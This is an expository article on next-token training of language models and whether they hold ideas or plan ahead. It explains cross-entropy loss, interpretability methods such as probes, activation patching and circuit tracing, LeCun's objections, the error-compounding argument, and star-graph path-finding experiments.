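# Next-token training, ideas and latent planning in language models

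## How language models are trained and examined

Developers train large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly by next-token prediction. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of such predictions, the model can write essays, answer questions and produce working code, one token at a time.

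Some people argue that a language model trained only to predict the next word cannot hold an idea that spans a paragraph, or choose an ending before writing the sentence that leads to it. Others point to experiments that appear to find such plans inside working models. Both sides rely on a few facts about training and a small set of experimental tools.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A token is the unit that a language model reads and writes. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. Common words usually stay whole and rare ones break into pieces. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer", in which "Leiden" becomes two tokens, "Lei" and "den", and every other word remains one. This scheme is a compromise between using whole words, which would require an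 enormous vocabulary and still fail on words absent from the training text, and using single letters, which would make every sequence very long.

Most large language models today are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in the original design, thousands in large models now). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in a small model and 96 in the largest version of GPT-3, and each layer adds something to it. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state, so a ten-token sentence in a 96-layer model has 960 hidden states. Researchers looking for ideas and plans in language models mostly examine these vectors.

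Each layer has two main parts. One of them, attention, brings in information from earlier positions. In the chapter on transformers from a 2025 draft of the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it with the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At that point "it" could mean the chicken (which might be tired) or the road (which might be wide). Attention gives both nouns a high weight, so the hidden state at "it" takes in something of each. In symbols, the layer computes a query vector qᵢ for the current position i, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ for each position j up to and including i. It scores each pair by the dot product qᵢ · kⱼ, divided by the square root of the key's length. The softmax function turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

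aᵢ = Σⱼ≤ᵢ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The layer's other part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. A mask sets the attention weight of every later token to zero, so information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. If the hidden state at the fifth token carries information about the ninth, the model must have computed it from the first five tokens.

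After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

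### The training objective

A model that predicts one token at a time also assigns a probability to whole texts, because of the chain rule of probability:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens in order, and the bar means "given". The rule is an identity and holds for any distribution over texts. Older language models used approximations. A bigram model, for instance, conditions each word only on the one before it, so it loses the subject of a sentence after a word or two. A transformer conditions on everything in its context window, which can hold many thousands of tokens.

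Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that occurred:

L = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Take the four-token sentence "The cat sat down" and suppose that a half-trained model assigns these made-up probabilities:

| Token that occurred | Text before it | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
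| The | (start of text) | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| cat | The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| sat | The cat | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| down | The cat sat | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The logarithms sum to 7.82, so the loss is 7.82 / 4 = 1.96. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.0004, the model's probability for the whole sentence, and the negative logarithm of 0.0004 is also 7.82. Lowering the average loss per token is therefore the same as raising the probability of the sentence. If training raises the probability of "cat" from 0.05 to 0.10, the loss drops to 1.78 and the probability of the sentence doubles. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss, called perplexity. For the original loss of 1.96, the perplexity is about 7, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

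The training algorithm works backwards from the loss to find how much each weight contributed to it, then adjusts all the weights slightly. Because of attention, this step trains the hidden state at each token to help predict later tokens as well as the next one. The prediction of "down" uses the hidden states at "The" and "cat", so the loss on "down" also changes the weights that produced those states.

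### Training text and generated text

In the calculation above, the model receives the true earlier tokens at every step, never its own output. Jurafsky and Martin use the standard name for this, teacher forcing. Suppose the text reads "The cat", but after "The" the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.08 and "cat" 0.05. The loss depends on the 0.05, and the next prediction still starts from "The cat".

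When the model is in use, there is no true next token to supply, so the program picks one from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. If the program picks "dog" after "The", all later predictions depend on "The dog", even if "dog" was a poor choice. Always picking the most probable token produces generic, repetitive writing, so most systems pick at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. Any plan inside the model has to work despite these random choices. The model can still use the computation behind earlier tokens, because each new position can attend to the hidden states at all previous positions.

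After next-token training, current models also undergo reinforcement learning. They write whole responses, and an algorithm adjusts them towards responses that score well with human raters or on an automatic check, such as whether code compiles. Reinforcement learning, as well as next-token prediction, may therefore have shaped what researchers find inside a finished chatbot.

### Tools for looking inside

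Most of the evidence about what hidden states contain comes from four techniques. They differ in how strong their evidence is, and the weakest is the easiest to use.

A probe is a small model trained to read one piece of information out of hidden states. For example, a researcher could collect 10,000 short stories, record the hidden state at the end of each opening sentence, and label each story by whether it ends happily. If a simple classifier trained on these vectors predicts the label correctly for 85 percent of stories that were not in its training data, the hidden states contain information about the ending. But the model may not use that information. The stories with happy endings might all have cheerful openings, in which case the probe has only detected the mood of the opening sentence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a clearer example. A probe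 could probably predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the task requires no planning. The paper also cites earlier work in which probes decoded information that the model did not use.

A probe shows what a researcher can read from a hidden state. To learn what the model uses, the researcher has to intervene by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

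In steering, the simplest intervention, the researcher adds a vector to a hidden state to push the output in a chosen direction. For example, one could average the hidden states from a hundred sentences about the sea, subtract the average for a hundred sentences about mountains, and add the difference to the hidden state while the model continues "On Saturday we drove to the". If "beach" then becomes more likely than "cabin", the direction has a causal effect on word choice. This doesn't show whether the model relies on that direction without steering. Because a large enough vector in almost any direction will disturb the output, a careful experiment compares the result with the effect of adding random vectors of the same size.

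Activation patching replaces a model's hidden states with ones saved from another run of the same model, rather than with artificial vectors. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by the saved one, and checks how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each layer and position shows where the model handles the landmark. The usual measure divides the change caused by the patch by the difference between the two unpatched runs. If the probability of "Paris" is 0.80 in the Louvre run, 0.05 in the Colosseum run and 0.65 after the patch, the result is (0.65 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.8, so this one activation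 accounts for most of the difference.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts differ only in the landmark, so the patch will not locate the components that detect that the sentence is in English. Copying activations from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the right answer, and copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show the difference with an imaginary mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron (a single unit of an MLP) responds to the pair. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the answer. In a run on random words, however, restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still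 missing.

In real models, some components take over when another fails. By one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the substitute compensates for about 70 percent of the lost effect, which makes an important component look minor. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to six billion weights, also found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the effect could lead to different results.

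Patching can locate a computation without revealing what it is about. Single neurons are little help here, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, directions in a model's activations that each respond to one recognisable concept. One way to obtain them is a transcoder, an extra network that learns to imitate one of the model's MLPs. From the MLP's input h it computes a long list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and from z it reconstructs the MLP's output:

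z = f(W_enc h + b_enc),  output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W and vectors b come from training, and f is a simple nonlinear function. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that this method differs from the older sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a set of activations rather than imitating the step from a layer's input to its output. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and at the tokens whose scores it raises.

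To explain a model's output, researchers join features into a circuit, a graph of which features drive which others between prompt and output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) sets out a method for doing this and applies it to an 18-layer language model. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the output scores, and each connection has a number for the direct effect of one node on another. In an invented example, the circuit for the prompt "The chef chopped the onion with a" might run from "chopped" to a feature for cutting, then to a feature for blades, and then to the output "knife". The graph is a hypothesis that researchers can test by changing features in the model. If setting the cutting feature to zero makes "spoon" more likely than "knife", the feature was affecting the output in the way its label implies.

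Circuits come closest to showing how a model arrives at a word, but they simplify the computation. The method holds the attention pattern fixed as it was on the prompt, so a circuit can miss a feature that acts by changing where the model attends. Whether transcoders are the right source of features is also unsettled. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many of their features are "neurons in disguise" and builds circuits from plain neurons instead. In its comparison on 30 prompts, one family of transcoders accounted for more of the model's computation than an equally small set of neurons did, but another did not.

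### Three separate questions

Research on next-token prediction addresses three separate questions. The first is whether a model that fully meets the training objective, by predicting the next token perfectly, could still be unable to express some idea or carry out some plan. The second is what training teaches in practice, when data and model size are limited and the model is given the true earlier tokens at every step. The third is what trained models do, which researchers test by changing a hidden state and checking whether the text changes. Arguments often mix these questions, even though a theorem about the loss does not show what a particular model learned, and a circuit found in one model may not exist in others trained the same way.

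## The argument that next-token training cannot carry ideas

The best-known critic of next-token training is Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. In a 2024 interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun said that a bilingual person can work out a mathematical point or picture a piece of carpentry before choosing whether to describe it in French or English, whereas language models "just produce one word after the other" without planning the answer. LeCun still held this view in September 2025, telling a seminar at New York University that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

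Others hold parts of the same view. Kambhampati and colleagues, who study automated planning, argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models cannot plan by themselves. In a long dialogue on the forum LessWrong, habryka and dxu discussed a more tentative version, with habryka leaning towards it and dxu mostly against. Put together, the argument has four premises:

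1. The training loss scores only the next token.
2. A model learns only what the loss scores.
3. An idea spans many tokens, and many different wordings can express it.
4. The model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token.

The argument's conclusion is that a language model holds no ideas and makes no plans. The premises about ideas and computation are roughly true, but the conclusion also depends on the two premises about the loss, which are misleading. LeCun also makes a separate argument about errors that build up as a model writes.

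### What the loss scores

The loss at each position measures the prediction of a single token, but these losses add up to the loss of the whole passage, as in the example of "The cat sat down". If the losses on an answer y to a prompt x sum to ℓ(y | x), the model's probability for the whole answer is exp(−ℓ(y | x)). Du and colleagues (2024) start from this formula when they compare the training loss of models of up to 32 billion weights with their performance on 12 tasks.

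A model could instead assign a probability to every possible 20-token passage at once and be trained to raise the probability of the passage that occurred. It would have exactly the same loss as a next-token model that gives passages the same probabilities. Some writers choose an ending first and then build a paragraph towards it, and their work follows some distribution over passages. A next-token model can match that distribution, and must match it to reach the lowest possible loss.

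The correct probability of even the first token in a passage depends on what could follow, because it is the sum of the probabilities of all the passages that begin with that token. Suppose that a guest will decline a dinner invitation with probability 0.3, and that every refusal begins with "Unfortunately" and no acceptance does. The correct probability for "Unfortunately" is 0.3, and a model can only get this right by estimating how likely a refusal is. But it does not have to choose between refusing and accepting before it writes the first word. It can pick "Unfortunately" 30 percent of the time, continue sensibly from whatever it picked, and still write refusals at the right rate. Perfect prediction is therefore compatible with planning but does not prove it.

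The losses on later tokens also shape what the model computes at earlier ones. Write hᵢ for a hidden state at position i and Lₜ for the loss on the prediction made at position t. The gradient, which tells the training algorithm how a small change in hᵢ would change the total loss L, is a sum:

∂L/∂hᵢ = Σₜ≥ᵢ ∂Lₜ/∂hᵢ

The terms for later positions are generally not zero, because those positions attend to keys and values that the model computed from hᵢ. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, a hidden state at the hundredth token has one term from its own prediction and almost 900 from later ones. The last layer is an exception because no attention follows it, so its output at each position affects only the prediction at that position.

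In the LessWrong dialogue, dxu pointed out that in real text the next token often depends on tokens far back in the context. habryka replied that this delayed credit for earlier computation was "really weird and confusing", and still thought that "one token at a time" described the training better than "reasoning across the whole context". The equation shows that the credit exists, but its size has to be found by experiment, and experiments have measured how much models pre-compute for later tokens.

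Next-token training can teach a model to store information for later, but the gradient gives it no credit for picking a first sentence that would make its own second sentence easier to write. The human author has already chosen the words in the training text, so training never tests the model's own choice of words.

### What a good predictor has to keep

Training changes a model's weights only according to their effect on the loss, so in one sense the model learns only what the loss scores. But the computation inside the model may still concern more than the next token. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares training to evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain through its effects on survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about either.

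The essay also cites a study by researchers at Anthropic of how the model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is purely a next-token task. They found that the model represents quantities such as the number of characters in the current line as positions on curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. The model learned to count because counting helps to predict line breaks, even though nothing in the loss scored counting.

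A more exact argument shows what an ideal predictor has to keep. Call two pasts h and h′ equivalent if every possible continuation is equally likely after both:

h ~ h′  if  p(future | h) = p(future | h′) for every future

Theorists call a text's group of equivalent pasts its predictive state. An ideal next-token predictor must distinguish any two pasts, h and h′, that are in different groups. Because the probabilities of future text differ after h and h′, the chain rule implies that there is some stretch of text w after which the next-token probabilities depend on which of the two came before. A predictor that gives the same probabilities in both cases is wrong in at least one of them, so it cannot reach the minimum expected cross-entropy, which requires the correct probabilities.

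Suppose two mystery stories differ in a single word: the butler hides a key in a teapot in one and in a clock in the other. The next paragraph is about the weather and is equally likely in both. Both stories then continue with "She found the key in the". If the stories are equally common, a predictor that has lost track of the hiding place gives "teapot" and "clock" a probability of one half each and has a loss of 1 bit (the unit when logarithms are to base 2), while a predictor that has kept track of it has no loss. The same reasoning applies to an author's opinion, or the point an essay is heading towards, as long as the earlier text holds some evidence of it and the later text depends on it.

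In the dialogue, dxu made a related point about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. Its neural network outputs probabilities for the next move only, but it learned by imitating the results of a search that looked many moves ahead. dxu therefore expected the network's internal computation to include some lookahead too. Much human text is also the product of planning. dxu's claim about AlphaZero was a conjecture, and habryka objected that any lookahead would have to fit into a single pass through the network.

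The predictive state is defined for an ideal predictor with unlimited data and computation, and real models fall short of it. The proof also does not establish where or when a model must work out a distinction. A recurrent network, which reads text once and keeps a running summary of fixed size, would have to carry the location of the key through the paragraph about the weather. A transformer can store the location in the hidden state at "teapot" and attend to that position when the key comes up again. So the argument shows that information about the past must remain available, but not that the model computes anything about a later sentence in advance.

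### One idea in many wordings

A small calculation shows how much of the training signal concerns ideas. Suppose a 20-token passage will state one of two equally likely ideas, that a bridge is safe or that it is unsafe. Each idea has eight equally likely wordings. The 16 possible passages each have a probability of 1/16, so the best achievable loss is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. One bit comes from uncertainty about the idea and three come from uncertainty about the wording.

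Now let the text before the passage include an inspection report that makes "unsafe" 90 percent likely. For a model that uses the report, the expected cost of the idea falls from 1 bit to

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

The saving averages 0.53 bits per passage, or about 0.027 bits per token over 20 tokens. Compared with ignoring the report, using it saves 0.85 bits on the 90 percent of passages that say "unsafe" and adds 2.32 bits on the rest. Representing the report better doesn't reduce the three bits for the wording.

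The signal is therefore real but weak. It may still matter, because developers work hard for gains of this size. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI had published for its own models on a fixed sample of its code. The log-perplexity (cross-entropy loss) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the equivalent saving in the bridge example is 0.018 per token, most of a year's progress at the earlier rate. The comparison is loose, since few passages in ordinary text depend so clearly on an idea and the OpenAI data consist of code.

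An average over 20 tokens also doesn't show how the saving is distributed among them. If the first five tokens are the same for both ideas and the sixth always reveals which idea is being expressed, the whole saving of 0.53 bits falls on the sixth token, where the signal is strong.

Paraphrase causes a different problem. Suppose that the passage in the training text is the third of the eight wordings of "unsafe", and compare three models:

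| Model | Probability of "unsafe" | Share of that for the third wording | Loss on the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about the bridge, all wordings equal | 0.90 | 1/8 | 3.15 bits |
| Right about the bridge, wrong about the wording | 0.90 | 1/100 | 6.80 bits |
| Wrong about the bridge, all wordings equal | 0.10 | 1/8 | 6.32 bits |

The model that is wrong about the bridge gets a better score than the model that is right about it but gave more probability to different words. The loss treats a paraphrase of the true passage as a different outcome, just as it does a contradiction. Over many passages, the loss does distinguish the two kinds of mistake, because a model that has both the idea and the wordings right scores better than one that has only one of them right. Because this takes many passages, some researchers want models to predict hidden states as well as tokens. Paraphrases could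 lie close together in hidden states.

### A fixed amount of computation per token

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun described the computation behind an answer as the size of the network multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer. This figure is the same for an easy question, a hard one and an undecidable one, whereas people spend longer on harder problems. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly argued that a system that spends constant time on each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". But they proposed using language models to suggest plans and separate programs to check them.

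The objection is sound for some problems. The time needed to solve planning puzzles can grow very quickly with their size, so no procedure with a fixed time limit can solve them all. The computation per token grows with the length of the context, because each new token attends to everything before it, but the number of steps that can follow one another is fixed. Given a prompt of 500 tokens, a 96-layer model computes 48,000 hidden states before it writes a word. Each state can draw on earlier positions only through the layer below, so the longest chain of dependent steps runs through 96 layers however long the prompt is. Reusing earlier hidden states gives the model more information to work with but does not lengthen this chain.

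Fixed depth is less of a restriction than it seems, because tasks that look sequential sometimes have parallel solutions. Suppose each place on a list has an arrow to another place, and the task is to find where following 256 arrows leads. Following them one by one takes 256 steps. A parallel method first finds where two arrows lead from every place, then uses those results to find where four lead, and keeps doubling until it reaches 256 after eight rounds. Other tasks may have no such shortcut. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of models solving grade-school mathematics, cites work from the same year by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that bounds how much sequential computation a transformer can do without writing it down.

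Writing removes the limit on depth. Each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer and passes through the whole stack again, so 1,000 tokens of written reasoning allow a chain of up to 96,000 layers. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, but later positions can also attend to the hidden states that produced it. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write out long reasoning before they answer, and these models tend to write more on harder problems. LeCun's formula still applies to them, but the number of tokens now varies with the question.

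The constant-time objection has most force against planning in a model's hidden states, and written reasoning does not help to settle whether a model plans there. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) accept that the objection applies to hidden states, but argue that models could still do a simpler, heuristic kind of planning. They note that people are poor planners in general but still plan ahead when they speak. Choosing a rhyme for the next line of a poem needs little computation, and earlier poetry programs managed it with fairly simple tools. This seems right to me, but it means only that 96 layers leave room for holding an idea or choosing an ending, not that a model uses that room.

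Models can do a growing amount of reasoning without writing it out, and better next-token prediction appears to be part of the reason. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after next-token training reason better when they have to answer without written steps. Some changes to the architecture also help. The link with perplexity would be surprising if next-token training taught only which words tend to follow which. However, the finding concerns success on problems and does not show whether the models planned, recalled more facts or used their layers more efficiently. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues more broadly in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large body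 of data, and that other methods mainly harness it.

### Errors that build up

LeCun's other argument concerns generated text. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, and that nothing can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then acceptable with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent per token, the argument gives a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37 that 100 tokens contain no error, and less than 0.01 for 500 tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the decay as a half-life of about log 2 / e, where e is the error rate. This is roughly 70 tokens at an error rate of 1 percent and 700 at 0.1 percent. Halving the error rate therefore only doubles the length a model can generate with the same probability of no errors.

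The algebra is correct, so the conclusion depends on the assumptions. Miranda lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" on the podcast. To see why independence matters, suppose a model misreads one question in ten. Each token has a 10 percent chance of being wrong in answers to those questions and no chance of being wrong in other answers. The average error rate is still 1 percent, but 90 percent of answers are entirely correct, whether they are 100 or 1,000 tokens long.

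Recovery changes the result even more. In Miranda's alternative model, the text is either on track or off track, with some chance of returning at each step. If each token takes the text off track with probability 0.01 and each later token brings it back with probability 0.2, the share of time on track settles at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01) = 0.95. The chance of never having made a mistake still falls to 0.37 after 100 tokens. That drop matters if every line has to be right, as in a formal proof that no one will revise, but much less if the model can correct its working before giving an answer. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits systems where a checker rejects invalid steps and the model tries again.

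There is evidence that a model can make a wrong step and still reach the right answer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* pointed out that models reasoning in writing sometimes reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports that correct answers often follow invalid written steps, especially on harder problems.

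The post also quotes a better version of LeCun's argument, which does not assume a constant error rate. A model learns from text that people wrote, but when generating, it has to continue its own. In a chess commentary, it may wrongly write that the queen has been captured. Chess books seldom contain such mistakes, so the model has had little practice correcting them, and it carries on as if the queen were gone. The commenter who described this problem blamed imitation rather than autoregressive generation. A model that had seen many of its own mistakes followed by corrections would learn to recover, but the commenter doubted that anyone could collect enough examples. Reinforcement learning offers a way round this, because the model practises on text that it wrote itself.

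A text's probability can be split exactly into one factor per token. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) observes that the compounding argument attributes the errors in generated text to this split. But if every factor were correct, generated text would follow the same distribution as human text at any length, so the errors must come from what the model has learned. A model that scored whole passages at once could learn wrong scores too.

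Small errors in the learned probabilities do add up in one respect, because they make the model easier to tell from a human writer as the text gets longer. If a model's loss is g above the minimum per token, a reader who knew both distributions would gain, from each token of human text, an average of g units of evidence that the model did not write it. With g = 0.03 in natural logarithms, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 100 tokens, and with g = 0.003 it takes about 1,000. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, uses this relation to treat a lower loss as the ability to pass as human for longer. But a text can be distinguishable from human writing and still make sense, just as two authors can both make sense and still be told apart by their styles.

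### What survives as a claim about learning

None of this shows that training on a finite amount of text will produce a model that represents ideas or plans. The argument is still plausible in a weaker form, which is that next-token training permits such a model but may be a poor way to reach it. In the bridge example, most of the loss comes from wording, so a model can improve for a long time by getting better at wording alone. Under teacher forcing, a model can also learn shortcuts that depend on the true earlier tokens and then fail when it has to make the first choice itself, as happens in a path-finding task on star-shaped graphs.

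In the LessWrong dialogue, habryka described another weakness of imitating people, whose writing habits suit human memory. A model that can see only the last 2,048 tokens would benefit from periodically restating a long problem before it drops out of view. People rarely need to do this, so their writing rarely shows it, and the loss does not encourage the habit. Even so, habryka guessed that a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach it. That would mean the training text lacks demonstrations of the habit, but the network is capable of learning it.

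## Planning tasks that next-token training fails to teach

The argument that errors compound over a long text assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that on some tasks, teacher forcing never produces a good next-token predictor, even though such a predictor would have the lowest loss. Checking the model's output and making it try again would then amount to guessing, because the model has not learned a plan it could carry out.

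### A fork in a small graph

Their test is a simple puzzle. A star graph has a start node in the middle and several arms of equal length. The model receives the graph as a shuffled list of edges, followed by the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. Take a graph with two arms:

7 → 8 → 1 → 14 → 6

7 → 3 → 12 → 5 → 9

The input might list the edges 12–5, 7–8, 14–6, 3–12, 1–14, 7–3, 5–9 and 8–1, then the start, 7, and the goal, 6. The correct answer is 7 8 1 14 6. The model's only real decision is at 7, where it must choose between 8 and 3. Following the edges backwards from 6 leads to 14, then 1, then 8, so 8 is the right choice. As *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out, an autoregressive model has to fit this whole search into the prediction of a single token.

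Under teacher forcing, the model makes these predictions:

| True answer so far | Next token | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | Work back from the goal: 6, 14, 1, 8 |
| 7 8 | 1 | Find the edge that begins with 8 |
| 7 8 1 | 14 | Find the edge that begins with 1 |
| 7 8 1 14 | 6 | Find the edge that begins with 14, or copy the goal |

After the fork, the model can predict every node but the first with one lookup, because the input contains the true previous node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its coach's involuntary signs. No single lookup predicts the first node after the fork, here 8, which they call an "indecipherable token". They argue that the shortcut removes the training signal that would have taught the model to find it.

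If the model were not given the true answer so far, predicting 14 would take one step back from the goal, predicting 1 would take two, and predicting 8 would take three. The easier predictions would train the steps that the harder ones need. With the shortcut, however, the model soon gives 1, 14 and 6 probabilities close to 100%. Their losses fall almost to zero, so these predictions no longer train the model to work backwards.

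Only the loss on 8 is left, and it falls only when the model gets every step right. If there were ten candidate operations for each of the three steps, one combination in 1,000 would predict 8 reliably, and a combination with two correct steps would do no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that finding the right combination therefore takes exponentially longer as the path grows. Their argument assumes the learner tries combinations blindly. They acknowledge that the search would be much shorter for a learner inclined to repeat one operation, since a star graph needs the same lookup at every step.

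Looking ahead still gives a lower loss, but training does not teach the model to do it. On this graph, a model that guesses at the fork and then uses the shortcut has a loss of 1 bit per answer, while a model that works backwards has a loss of zero.

### Accuracy against chance

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape, with node numbers drawn at random from 0 to 99, and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. They used a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, GPT-2 Large, which is a 36-layer transformer pretrained on ordinary text, and Mamba, a recurrent network. The table gives the percentage of new graphs for which each model wrote the whole path correctly. Path length includes the start node, so the graph above is the smallest shape.

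| Arms, path length | Chance | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba | GPT-2 Large, teacherless | GPT-2 Large, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2, 20 | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5, 5 | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10, 5 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20, 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, no model beat chance by more than a fraction of a percentage point. The models fitted their training examples on all but the 20-arm graphs, so they had memorised the first step for graphs they had seen and guessed it for new ones. To check for the shortcut, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that node's arm to its end at least 95.9 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Given the right first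 node, the small transformer stayed accurate on paths of up to 40 nodes, so compounding errors did not cause the failure.

Teacherless training, which Monea and colleagues proposed as a way to speed up generation, replaces the true answer tokens in the input with a dummy token. The model has to predict every node from only the graph, the start and the goal, so it cannot use the shortcut. With this training, GPT-2 Large solved the three shapes shown in the table and a fourth, with two arms and a path length of ten. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as one would expect if it was working backwards. Since it received none of the answer, it must have worked out the path before it gave the first node. But the small transformer solved only the smallest shape and Mamba solved none, and in most of the failures the model could not even fit the training examples.

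The last column shows GPT-2 Large's results when it wrote the path from goal to start, which takes one lookup per node. The other two models also did well in this order, except on the 20-arm graphs. All three could learn the lookups, but whether ordinary training could teach them to solve the puzzle depended on the order in which they wrote the path.

### Making the task learnable

The first node is hard to learn even without the shortcut. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to write only the first node, where the shortcut is unavailable, it still performed at chance. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, found the same with a smaller transformer. The shortcut matters because it lets the model predict the later nodes without planning, so training on them no longer provides the help it might have given with the first.

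Frydenlund traced part of the difficulty to the shuffling of the edges. These models pass information only forwards, so they need different rules for joining two edges of an arm, depending on which edge comes first. When the edges of each arm stayed together in order and the goal came before the graph, the model learned the task in all 11 trials at every size from two to five arms. But that version has an easier solution, because the model can count back a fixed number of positions from the goal. Limited expressive power does not explain the difficulty, since Frydenlund also proved that a transformer of this kind can represent a solution for shuffled edges.

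Five months later, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got such models to solve small shuffled graphs, mostly with standard next-token training. One change was to pick the goal from anywhere along the arm. In the example, the path from 7 would then end at 1 in some training items, where choosing the right branch at the fork takes only one step back from the goal, and at 14 in others, where it takes two. Mixing arms of different lengths also worked, as did hiding some of the true answer tokens or replacing them with random nodes.

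The shortcut is still available when only the goals or lengths vary, so Frydenlund concludes that the models need easier versions of the same problem and that preventing the shortcut is unnecessary. The results are good evidence against the claim that next-token training cannot teach the task at all, but none of the changes kept working as the graphs grew. Under conditions closer to the original, varying the goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 trials.

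Another of Frydenlund's experiments casts doubt on whether the puzzle measures planning. The models first had to list every arm's first node together with its last node, which involves no choice between arms. They solved the task in only 4 of 80 trials, because even when they had identified one end of an arm, they could not follow the chain of shuffled edges to the other end.

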